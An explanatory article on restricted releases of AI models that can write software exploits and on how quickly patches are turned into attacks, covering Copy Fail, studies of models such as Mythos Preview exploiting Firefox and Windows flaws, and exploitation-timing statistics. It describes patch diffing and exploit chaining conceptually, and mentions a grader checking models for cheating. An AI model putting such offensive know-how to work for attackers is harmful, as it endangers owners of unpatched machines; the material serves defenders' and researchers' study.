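# Restricted release of AI models with offensive cyber capability, and the shrinking time from software flaw to attack

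## Software flaws, patches and restricted models

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider do something the machine's owner never permitted, such as read private files or take over the whole system. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability. Until recently, defenders trying to repair vulnerabilities and attackers trying to exploit them needed the same rare skills to find them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now do much of this work. Several of the laboratories that build them have responded with restricted releases, either giving the model only to selected or verified users or giving it to everyone with some abilities blocked.

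On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to chosen organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). In July, Google reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners (Popa and Flynn, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, 2026).

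Once a flaw becomes public, the software's makers and users have to repair it before somebody exploits it. A model that writes attacks quickly leaves them less time, which is much of the worry behind decisions to restrict such models.

### The life of one flaw

In 2017 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, added an optimisation to a part of the kernel that handles encryption. It contained a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine gain complete administrator control. The flaw, now called Copy Fail, remained for nine years until Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found it with the company's AI code-analysis tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*. Most of the dates below come from a notice by UCLA's security office, *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation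 Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*.

| Date | What happened | Where this lies in the flaw's life |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Developers introduce the mistake | Zero-day, unknown to the makers |
| 23 March 2026 | Theori reports it privately to the Linux security team | Known to the makers, no fix yet |
| 1 April | Developers add a fix to the main Linux source code | The patch gap opens |
| 22 April | The flaw receives a CVE number | |
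| 29 April | Theori publishes the flaw; working attack code is public within a day | N-day on machines without the fix |
| 1 May | The US government lists it as exploited | Attacks under way |
| Afterwards | Owners install the fix, machine by machine | The patch gap closes, separately for each |

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about, so they have had zero days to prepare. People also use the word for a flaw that attackers exploit before any patch exists. An N-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has made public and patched but that remains on machines without the update. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and a given machine installing it.

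Copy Fail does not quite fit these labels. Linux developers work in the open, so anyone could see the fix four weeks before Theori announced what it was for. But most people get Linux from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Debian, whose maintainers have to build and ship their own updated package. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), an advisory from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned the day after the announcement that no distribution had yet done this. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* says instead that the major distributions had patched the flaw before the announcement. CERT-EU is probably right, because it was writing for administrators who would have had to install those packages, and it told them to apply a temporary workaround instead. CERT/CC (2026), a US centre that coordinates such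 reports, did not notify Gentoo, Microsoft and other vendors until 6 May. Debian, Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat did eventually provide the fix.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for a single flaw. Copy Fail's is CVE-2026-31431. The US Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created it in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch any flaw listed there within set periods, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

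CISA added Copy Fail to the catalogue on the Friday after publication, so attackers had needed at most two days from publication, or up to thirty from the fix in the main source code. Analysts call this interval the time to exploit. Its length depends heavily on where the counting starts, and it can be negative if the attack came before the patch. Copy Fail was also less useful to an intruder than the speed of its exploitation suggests. Spencer McIntyre of the security firm Rapid7 told CyberScoop that an attacker already needed a foothold on the machine, through a legitimate account or some other flaw.

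### Coordinated disclosure and the patch gap

Theori's private report to the Linux team was the first step in coordinated disclosure, a custom in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes details only after a fix or an agreed deadline. For flaws that its own models find, Anthropic sets a deadline of 90 days plus a further 45, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

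The disclosure of a flaw in React, a toolkit that many websites run on, was more orderly in December 2025. The flaw let anyone on the internet run their own code on an affected server, and it scored 10.0, the maximum, on the industry's severity scale. According to React (2025), security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November, and engineers at Meta confirmed it the next day and had a fix on 1 December. They then spent two days working with hosting companies, which put temporary protections in place. On 3 December they released the fix and the CVE number together, so the fix was not public before the flaw was announced.

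Davidson held back the attack code to give people time to patch. This helped only briefly, because someone else's genuine version was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement, according to Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).

Thirty hours is far less than most updates take to arrive. The Firefox browser is near the best case, because it updates itself and needs only a restart. Yet *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Firefox's public source code and the release that carried it to users, among the patches studied. Microsoft ships most Windows fixes once a month. Its automatic patching service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the devices it covers, and forces a restart only on day 11. Hospital equipment and industrial controllers can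 take much longer, because their owners may be able to stop them only at fixed times or may depend on the manufacturer for updates. According to Verizon figures reported by CyberScoop, in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, and the median time to do so was 43 days.

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the software before and after the fix, a practice known as patch diffing. When CISA (2026) issued new patching rules to federal agencies in June, it warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes.

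### Finding, triggering and exploiting

Finding a software flaw is only the first step toward breaking into a machine. Mythos Preview found a bug in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Two counters in the code had different sizes, and a strange enough video could make them collide. Finding the flaw means noticing that this can happen. Triggering it means building a video that makes the program write a few bytes in the wrong place and crash. The file or code that does this is called a proof of concept. An exploit goes further and uses the vulnerability to gain access, control or data. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn the FFmpeg bug into an exploit.

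Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, put the distinction in practical terms: a proof of concept shows that an attacker can reach a bug, not that the attacker can do any harm with it. (Usage is loose, all the same. The "proof of concept" for Copy Fail handed over the whole machine, which makes it an exploit.)

Using a flaw to take control of a system is harder than using it to cause a crash, mostly because the attacker must get past further defences. Designers of operating systems assume that flaws will turn up, so they add protections that make them harder to exploit. The Linux kernel, for instance, loads its code and data at random places in memory, so an attacker who has found a way to overwrite memory still does not know what they are overwriting. Browsers run a web page's code in a sandbox, which gives it little access to the rest of the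 computer.

A single vulnerability usually allows one forbidden action, such as reading or changing a piece of memory. With the defences switched on, neither is much use alone, so the exploit writer has to chain several vulnerabilities together. One might reveal where code and data are in memory, and another might let the attacker change the record of who is an administrator. The exploit should preferably work the first time, because the attacker may get only one attempt.

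Few people could write a working exploit, and fewer could do it for a product like Windows, whose source code is not public, because they first had to reconstruct how it worked from the compiled program. Xiao and colleagues say that scarce expertise held back exploit-writing more than any other step in an N-day attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* makes the same point about zero-days, noting that tools that find bugs automatically have existed for decades, but the labour of turning a bug into an exploit always slowed attackers down.

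The model's ability to write working exploits alarmed Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. That comparison rests on the testers' estimate, not a timed contest, but Cheng and colleagues name the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. An attacker with a working exploit still has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

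### What a model does when it examines code

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. When used as an agent, it works in a loop, using tools to open files and run commands, reading the results and choosing the next step.

Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic's simple procedure for finding flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It adds extra checks if the result is unclear, then repeats the process. Finally, it reports either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.

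Any one attempt may fail, so the researchers run many copies of the model in parallel. They first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file of fixed constants gets a 1, and one that handles data from the internet might get a 5. Each copy starts on a different file, and the highest-rated files go first. Another copy reads the finished reports and removes those that are correct but trivial. Human specialists check the serious ones before Anthropic sends them to the software's makers.

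Running the program matters because models can be confidently wrong about code. When a program mishandles memory, an existing tool detects the illegal access as it happens, which confirms that the bug is real. No such test exists for logic flaws, where the program follows its code exactly but the code does not match what its designers intended, as when a login page lets in someone without a password. Copy Fail was a logic flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also finds logic flaws reliably, but they acknowledge that they cannot confirm them with nearly the same certainty.

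### The forms a restricted release can take

The most restrictive choice is not to release the model. Only the laboratory's own staff can use it, and outside defenders benefit only from the flaws those staff report.

A stricter approach is to release a model only to chosen partners. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies and foundations whose software much of the world depends on, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Its stated aim was to give defenders an ability that attackers could not yet freely obtain. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* collected comments from readers who suspected that the model was too expensive to offer widely, or that the secrecy was good marketing.

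With verified tiers, the laboratory publishes conditions for access and lets people apply. OpenAI checks the identity of individual defenders and asks for more evidence before it grants access to more permissive models. Anthropic moved in this direction on 6 October 2026, when it opened a programme with three levels of access and placed its original partners in one of them. Google's arrangement, which launched on 2 September, falls between partners and tiers, as Flynn announced the launch in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Organisations can apply, but Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* provides for background checks on each applicant and forbids members to share or resell access.

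The loosest form of restriction is to release the model to everyone but block some functions. Separate automated systems called misuse classifiers read requests or answers and stop the ones that look harmful.

A laboratory can use several of these forms at once. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example based on the React flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refuses to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stricter checks, also prepares the live attack. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.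 The restriction therefore limited who could use abilities that the public model largely shared, whereas the model Anthropic withheld from general release in April was much better at writing exploits than any of its publicly available models.

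## How a patch becomes an attack, and how fast models do it

A patch shows where a flaw was and often how to trigger it, because many fixes add a check that the original programmers left out.

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) gives a simplified example based on a real flaw in Internet Explorer. A program takes a number from the user, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside memory with as many bytes as the sum. The program can only hold numbers up to about 4.29 billion, after which the count starts again from zero. A user who enters the largest possible number therefore gets only two bytes, and when the program tries to use the larger amount it expected, it can overwrite adjacent memory. The patch adds one line, which stops the program if the sum is not larger than the number the user entered.

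Only three of the 4.29 billion possible inputs trigger this flaw, so trying numbers at random on the old version would almost never find one. Someone who has read the patch only has to work out which numbers fail the new check.

### Comparing the two versions

With open-source software, patch diffing takes little effort, because developers publish each change line by line. They also tend to do so well before any warning. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVE entries that linked to a fix on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. In 97.1% of cases, the fix appeared there before the CVE entry did. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147, so some fixes must have been public for much longer than 18 days before users had a reason to install them. An attacker watching a project's changes still has to work out which ones fix security flaws,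 and the developers may not say.

Windows is harder, because attackers have only the compiled programs. Comparison tools turn the old and new files back into something closer to readable code, pair up their functions (the small units that make up a program) and list the ones that differ. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, used this method to build a test of bug-finding models, so that they could tell whether a model might have seen a fix during training. A Windows update changes many functions for reasons unrelated to security, so a language model picked out the suspicious changes. An AI agent then examined both versions and described the flaw that the fix had closed. The researchers reviewed each report by hand and ended up with 228 repaired flaws in eleven Windows components.

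An agent was less successful in *Patch2Vuln*, where David and Gervais (2026) gave it only the compiled files from 20 Ubuntu security updates. It located a function that the fix had changed in 10 of the updates and named the right kind of flaw in 11. In six cases, the right function never reached the model because the comparison tool or the ranking of its results had left it out. Much of the trouble therefore came from the older tools around the model, which developers could improve without a better model.

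### The idea before language models

Brumley and colleagues tested whether a computer could turn a patch into an attack without human help. Their system first used an existing comparison tool to list the checks that a patch had added. For each new check, it built a formula describing the inputs that would reach the check and fail it. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then looked for such an input. The researchers ran that input on the unpatched version to see whether it did harm.

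The researchers turned patches into attacks for all five Microsoft programs they tried, usually within minutes. The fastest case took under 30 seconds, including the time to compare the patched and unpatched versions. Their method worked backward from a check that the patch had added, so it couldn't handle other kinds of fixes, such as enlarging a block of memory that was too small.

The researchers concluded that defenders should assume that anyone with a patch already has an exploit. At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the computers using Windows Update to check for updates, so the first people to receive a patch could in principle have attacked other computers before those computers could update.

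They used the word "exploit" for any input that broke a safety rule, including one that merely crashed the program. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post from a security firm, called the claim overstated for this reason. According to the post, going from a patch to a working exploit takes five steps:

1. Find the changed code.
2. Work out what input would make the new check fail.
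3. Find a way to get that input to the faulty code from outside.
4. Turn the fault into control of the machine, past its defences.
5. Adapt the result to different versions of the target.

Brumley and colleagues had automated working out the input, which in the blogger's experience usually took a person a couple of minutes. Getting the input to the faulty code was the hardest part, and getting past the defences could take days. This criticism is a little harsh, since the researchers did take control of three of the five programs by repeating the attack until the memory happened to be arranged as they needed. But the post was right that reaching the faulty code and getting past the defences took most of the work, and language models have since begun to do that work.

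According to the same post, someone probably had a working exploit for a major new flaw within 24 hours of the patch. Exploits within a day of a patch are therefore not new, but in 2008 they took a skilled team, which could produce them for only a few patches. Errata Security managed a couple a month. Many serious attacks came long after the patch, such as the WannaCry worm of 2017, which struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix.

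Brumley and colleagues also suggested three ways to reduce the advantage that patches give attackers. First, a vendor could hide the real fix among many meaningless changes, though Errata Security expected attackers to write tools that undid this, and thought it would make patches slower and buggier. Second, the vendor could send out the patch encrypted and publish the short key once most computers had a copy. Computers that were switched off would still miss it, and everyone else would wait longer for protection. Third, computers could pass patches to one another so that everyone received them at about the same time. Microsoft still posts its patched files openly each month on the day of release.

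### Language models take on known flaws

Early tests gave the language model a written description of the flaw. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 known flaws, mostly in web software, and built a simple agent in 91 lines of code. With the CVE description and five attempts at each flaw, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15. The nine other models tested exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one, so at that point it could rarely find a flaw by itself. The agent could also search the web and may have found some exploit instructions there.

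Having the patch also helped AI agents reproduce flaws. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a system of several AI agents that rebuild a vulnerable program, attack it and check each other's work. It reproduced 428 of 841 published flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. When the researchers withheld the patch for 15 flaws that the system could reproduce reliably, it reproduced only 10. The agents still had published instructions for triggering the flaws, but they used up their budgets searching through irrelevant code. Dividing the work among agents made an even larger difference, as a single agent using o3, an advanced OpenAI model of the time, reproduced none of the 15.

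Newer models depend much less on such arrangements. Tran and colleagues tested models on 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, giving them the fix and the surrounding code but no report of the flaw. When the researchers simply asked for a working proof of concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, produced one for 19.5% of the flaws. Qwen3.7-Plus, a recent Chinese model, produced one for 77.9%. The researchers' own method, which rewrites the request after each failure, raised Qwen3.7-Plus's rate to 85.3% and cost at most 25 cents per flaw. These figures may overstate the newer model's ability, because at least some of the flaws are years old and its training data could have included them.

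The Linux kernel is a far harder target than a JavaScript package because triggering a kernel flaw often takes several operations in the right order and at the right moment. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patches for 100 kernel flaws, with no internet access. It crashed the unpatched kernel in 56 cases. Attempts, including failures, took an average of 19 minutes and cost an average of $4. All 100 flaws came from a Google programme that rewards people for demonstrating attacks, so human experts had already shown they were exploitable. Pu and colleagues stopped at the crash, so these figures exclude the slow work of getting past the kernel's defences.

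### Anthropic's study of June 2026

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested the rest of the process in two experiments, one on Firefox and one on Windows. In each, they asked first for a crash and then for a full exploit.

For Firefox, the researchers chose 18 security patches to the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages and is attackers' usual entry point. Each model got the published code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and one copy of the engine from before the fix and one from after. The researchers removed the test Mozilla's developers had written to check the fix, because it would have shown how to trigger the flaw. They also withheld the security advisory and the original bug report. Each model worked with a command line and a text editor, without internet access, and had three attempts at each flaw.

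A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version and left the new one running, which ruled out crashes from unrelated bugs. Mythos Preview produced 14 proofs of concept, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach, again only on the old version. Mythos Preview produced exploits for eight flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Both times are far shorter than the median 19-day wait for the Firefox release.

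The Windows experiment used 21 kernel flaws that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. The researchers had no source code, so they gave the models the compiled files from before and after the patch, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a list of the changed functions and Microsoft's public advisory. An attacker could have had all of this on the day Microsoft released the patch. The model then attacked a live Windows machine from an account with few privileges.

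Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 took under six hours and cost about $2,200. The model then turned eight of the flaws into exploits that gave the ordinary account complete control of the machine. The exploits cost about $15,700 in total, roughly $2,000 each. To confirm an exploit, the researchers recompiled the code and ran it on a fresh machine, and a separate AI grader checked for cheating.

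| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crashes, of 18 flaws | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: crashes, of 21 flaws | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: exploits | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8, the best publicly available Claude model in the study, came close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but was far behind at exploiting them. On Windows, it found ways to read and write protected memory and to learn where things were stored, but could not combine them into an exploit. The older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one Firefox exploit, and only Mythos Preview completed a Windows exploit. Mythos Preview was also more dependable. Xiao and colleagues gave three of the models 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview caused a crash on every attempt for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

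Microsoft publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and many organisations would patch the likely ones first. It had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and it also took over the machine with one rated unlikely.

Press reports disagree about how long the Windows exploits took. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) gives 5.7 hours for the slowest, while SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* says all eight were ready within 18 hours. Axios may have reported the time for the slowest crash instead, since the study says all 18 crashes took under six hours. The longer figure is safer to use. By that figure, the researchers' remark that one person could turn a month's patches into exploits in "a single afternoon"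 looks optimistic, though 18 hours is still very fast.

### What the study leaves out

The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running on its own. In the full browser, an attacker who took over the engine would normally still need another flaw to escape the sandbox. The Windows flaws were all local, so an attacker already had to be able to run programs on the machine. A real intruder might use a browser flaw to get in and a kernel flaw to take over, but Xiao and colleagues did not test whether a model could combine the two. They also set up their test machines to crash as soon as a program misused memory, which makes it easier for a model to detect that it has triggered the flaw.

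The researchers reconstructed after the fact the timeline in which Mythos Preview had a Firefox exploit within an hour of the patch, 18 days before the release. The patches had been public for at least 90 days when they chose them. An attacker working at the time would also have had to pick out the 18 security fixes from the other changes Mozilla's developers were making. Windows attackers don't have this problem, because Microsoft announces the flaws and releases the patches at the same time.

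The published times are the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. An attacker can run all three at once, so this makes little difference to speed, but the attacker has to pay for all three. The researchers had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could have got from the models. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a working exploit is only one part of a campaign.

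Some of the test conditions made the models' task harder than an attacker's would be. The models had no internet access and only very basic tools, and in the Firefox test they lacked the advisory. A determined attacker could provide internet access, better tools and the advisory, and could have a human expert help when the model got stuck. The study therefore probably understates what a skilled group could do with an unrestricted model of this kind, but it provides little evidence about what a beginner could do with a public one.

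### Exploits against Windows update schedules

Xiao and colleagues compared their results with Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic patching service for organisations. Autopatch updates a few devices first and the others in stages, so that a faulty update does not disable everything at once. Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch groups policies* lists the default timings for each group of devices. The last column is the wait plus the deadline.

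| Group of devices | Wait before the update (days) | Deadline after that (days) | Forced installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | 0 | Day 0 |
| Ring 1 | 1 | 2 | Day 3 |
| Ring 2 | 5 | 2 | Day 7 |
| Ring 3 | 9 | 5 | Day 14 |
| Last | 10 | 3 | Day 13 |

The test group receives the Windows update immediately, so the study's claim that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any device received it is slightly too strong. If the exploits took 18 hours, the claim holds for the other groups. Ring 1 would receive the update about six hours after the last exploit was ready, and Ring 3 more than eight days after. The researchers also state that 90% of devices are typically offered the update within seven days, which can be right only if an organisation keeps at most a tenth of its devices in the two slowest groups.

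Some computers take longer still. Microsoft's *Windows quality update end user experience* describes an employee who returns from holiday on day 14 and switches on a computer that has missed the whole update process. Windows then waits two more days before forcing a restart on day 16.

Organisations have a reason to delay updates, which sometimes break things. After the June 2026 update, Office programs froze on some computers running Check Point security software, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026). Still, *Protect your estate* (AriaUpdated, 2026), an April post on Microsoft's blog for IT staff, advised installing security updates within three days, where many organisations had allowed 14 or 28. Some Windows updates no longer need a restart, and since May Autopatch has installed these by default on eligible devices. Four companies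 that already used them reached 90% coverage in half the time, according to *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Chris_Tulip, 2026). But a computer updated after three days is still exposed for about two days after a model like Mythos Preview could have finished its exploits.

### How much exposure a faster exploit adds

A simple calculation gives a sense of what the lost time costs. Suppose that a patch comes out on day 0 and that the share of machines without it halves every 43 days, a figure borrowed from the median repair time that Verizon reported for 2025. After 43 days half the machines are unpatched, after 86 days a quarter, and so on. A machine counts as exposed on every day when an exploit exists and it lacks the patch. If H is the halving time and T is the day the exploit appears, adding up all the exposed days gives an average per machine of

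exposure = (H ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−T/H)

where ln 2 is about 0.693.

If the exploit appears on day 30, 62% of machines are still unpatched, and the average machine is then exposed for about 38 days. If it appears on day 1, 98% are unpatched and the average rises to about 61 days. For an organisation with 1,000 machines, the earlier exploit adds about 23,000 machine-days in which an attack could succeed.

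| | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched share halves every 43 days | 38 days | 61 days |
| Unpatched share halves every 7 days | 0.5 days | 9 days |

Faster patching can more than offset the faster exploit. With a halving time of seven days, average exposure falls to about nine days, compared with 38 days for slow patchers when exploits took a month. A halving time of about 27 days would be enough to return exposure to 38 days. Faster exploits alone can increase exposure only so far. With a 43-day halving time, even an instant exploit gives 62 days of exposure.

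In relative terms, though, exposure increases most for organisations that patch quickly. When exploits took a month, they had updated nearly everything before the attacks began, and their machines were exposed for half a day on average. With an exploit on day 1, that average is about 18 times higher. The slow organisation's exposure rises by only 60%, because most of its machines would have been exposed anyway.

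The example assumes that owners patch at a steady rate and that every machine eventually gets the patch. Some machines never do, which would make the true totals higher. The example also treats all exposed days alike, although attackers may be most active in the first week or lose interest after a few months, and it assumes that they have the exploit as soon as it is possible to make one. Exposure only makes an attack possible, and most exposed machines may never be attacked.

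The calculation also counts exposure only from the day owners can first install the patch. For software like Firefox, the fix is visible a median of 19 days earlier, so an exploit written one day after the fix appears leaves every machine exposed for 18 days before anyone can install the patch. Such an exploit would raise average exposure from 61 days to about 80 for the slow organisation, and from nine to about 28 for the fast one. Most of the fast organisation's exposure would then come from the wait for the release, which only the software's maker can shorten.

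## Whether real attacks have become faster, and AI's part in it

The exposure calculation assumes that attackers have an exploit as soon as anyone could write one. Several security companies publish annual figures on how quick real attackers actually are. For 2025, those figures range from minus seven days to 120 days. The companies measure the time between different events and count different flaws, so their figures do not really contradict one another.

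### How three companies measure the time to exploit

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, calculates the average number of days from a flaw's patch to the first known attack, using flaws that it knows attackers have exploited. A negative figure means that the first attack came before the patch, on average. SecurityBuzz's *Cybercriminals Shave Exploitation Times to Record Lows* reports that the average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020–21, 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives an estimated −7 days for 2025.

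VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, measures the delay between the day a flaw's CVE entry is published and the earliest evidence of an attack. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws for which such evidence first emerged in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that this share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, but that the median delay shortened from 120 days to 80.

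A CVE entry often appears well after the fix. The gap was three weeks for Copy Fail and a median of 18 days for the open-source flaws that Tran and colleagues examined. Some flaws that attackers exploited "on or before publication" were therefore already N-days, with a fix that anyone could study. Garrity also warns that not all flaws exploited on the day of publication are zero-days.

Rapid7 (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to the day CISA adds it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, counting only flaws of high or critical severity. Between 2024 and 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. The mean is much higher than the median because a few flaws reach the catalogue very late. Having fewer of these late additions could halve the mean, with little change for the typical flaw.

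CISA lists a flaw some time after the first attack, because somebody has to notice the attack and CISA has to act on the evidence. If CISA acted faster, Rapid7's figure would shrink even if attackers were no faster. CISA also lists far fewer flaws than VulnCheck, 245 in 2025 against 884. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against real vulnerable machines it runs as decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws.

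All three companies miss attacks that nobody detected. Even for known attacks, the first date is often secret or given only as a month or a quarter, so Mandiant considers its figures conservative, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Real attacks probably begin somewhat earlier than any of these series indicate.

### How an average falls below zero

Mandiant's average of minus seven days is negative because it combines attacks on zero-days and N-days. Each zero-day is exploited before its patch and enters the average as a negative number, while each N-day enters as zero or more. A negative average therefore doesn't mean that patches no longer matter. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a short note on Google's security forum, reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant studied for 2023 were zero-days and 41 were N-days.

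Some invented numbers show how little the average reveals. Suppose that 70% of exploited flaws are zero-days, which attackers first use 18 days before the patch on average, and that the other 30% are N-days, which they first exploit 60 days after it. The mean is

0.7 × (−18) + 0.3 × 60 ≈ 5 days

which matches Mandiant's figure for 2023. Any one of three changes would bring it down to −7:

| | Share of zero-days | Zero-days: first attack | N-days: first attack | Mean |
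|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 18 days before patch | 60 days after patch | 5 days |
| More zero-days | 86% | 18 days before | 60 days after | −7 days |
| Zero-days used earlier | 70% | 36 days before | 60 days after | −7 days |
| N-days exploited sooner | 70% | 18 days before | 19 days after | −7 days |

Only the last change would mean attackers had become faster at turning patches into exploits, which is the fear about AI and patch diffing.

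Google's counts make it unlikely that a growing share of zero-days explains the fall since 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, counted 90 zero-days among the flaws disclosed in 2025. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news article on the group's later work, gives a total of 127 exploited flaws for that year. If the two counts cover the same kinds of flaws, zero-days made up 71% of the total, compared with 70% in 2023. The remaining explanations are faster N-day attacks, longer use of zero-days before the patch, or better detective work that traces zero-day attacks further back, and the average can't distinguish between them.

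Separate figures for N-days in 2023 do point to faster attacks. According to CPO Magazine, attackers exploited 12% of them within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Only two N-days took more than six months, whereas at least a quarter of exploited flaws took that long in earlier years. But the sample was only 41 N-days, so the 12% exploited within a day amounts to five flaws.

The press has often confused the two kinds of attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* applied the five-day mean to zero-days alone, which makes little sense because attackers use a zero-day before a patch exists. Repetition can also make one figure look like several independent findings. One copy of *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report by Qualys, which sells patching tools, gives the average time to exploit as −7 days, while another Qualys copy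 gives −1 day in an almost identical passage. These are Mandiant's figures for 2025 and 2024 respectively, so Qualys was probably repeating Mandiant, although it cites its own billion patching records as support.

### Exploited flaws and all flaws

Of the 884 exploited flaws that VulnCheck counted, attackers had exploited 256 (28.96%) on or before publication. This share of exploited flaws is easily misquoted as a share of all flaws, as in Infosecurity Magazine's headline *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, though the article itself words it correctly. Attackers never exploit most published flaws. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* reports 48,196 CVE entries published that year, so attackers exploited roughly 0.5% of published flaws on or before publication.

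VulnCheck also compares the number of newly exploited flaws with the number newly published. This ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and had fallen to 1.4% by the first half of 2026. Over the last six months of that period, the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% and the number of published flaws by 45%. Publication has continued to surge since, and the total for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

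The 1.4% only approximates the chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw, because many of the newly exploited flaws are years old and attackers may yet exploit flaws published this year. The ratio can also fall while the danger grows. If AI tools find thousands of minor flaws that no attacker wants, the ratio falls without reducing the number of attacks that owners face.

The number of exploited flaws has in fact risen on every count for 2026, by amounts that vary a good deal:

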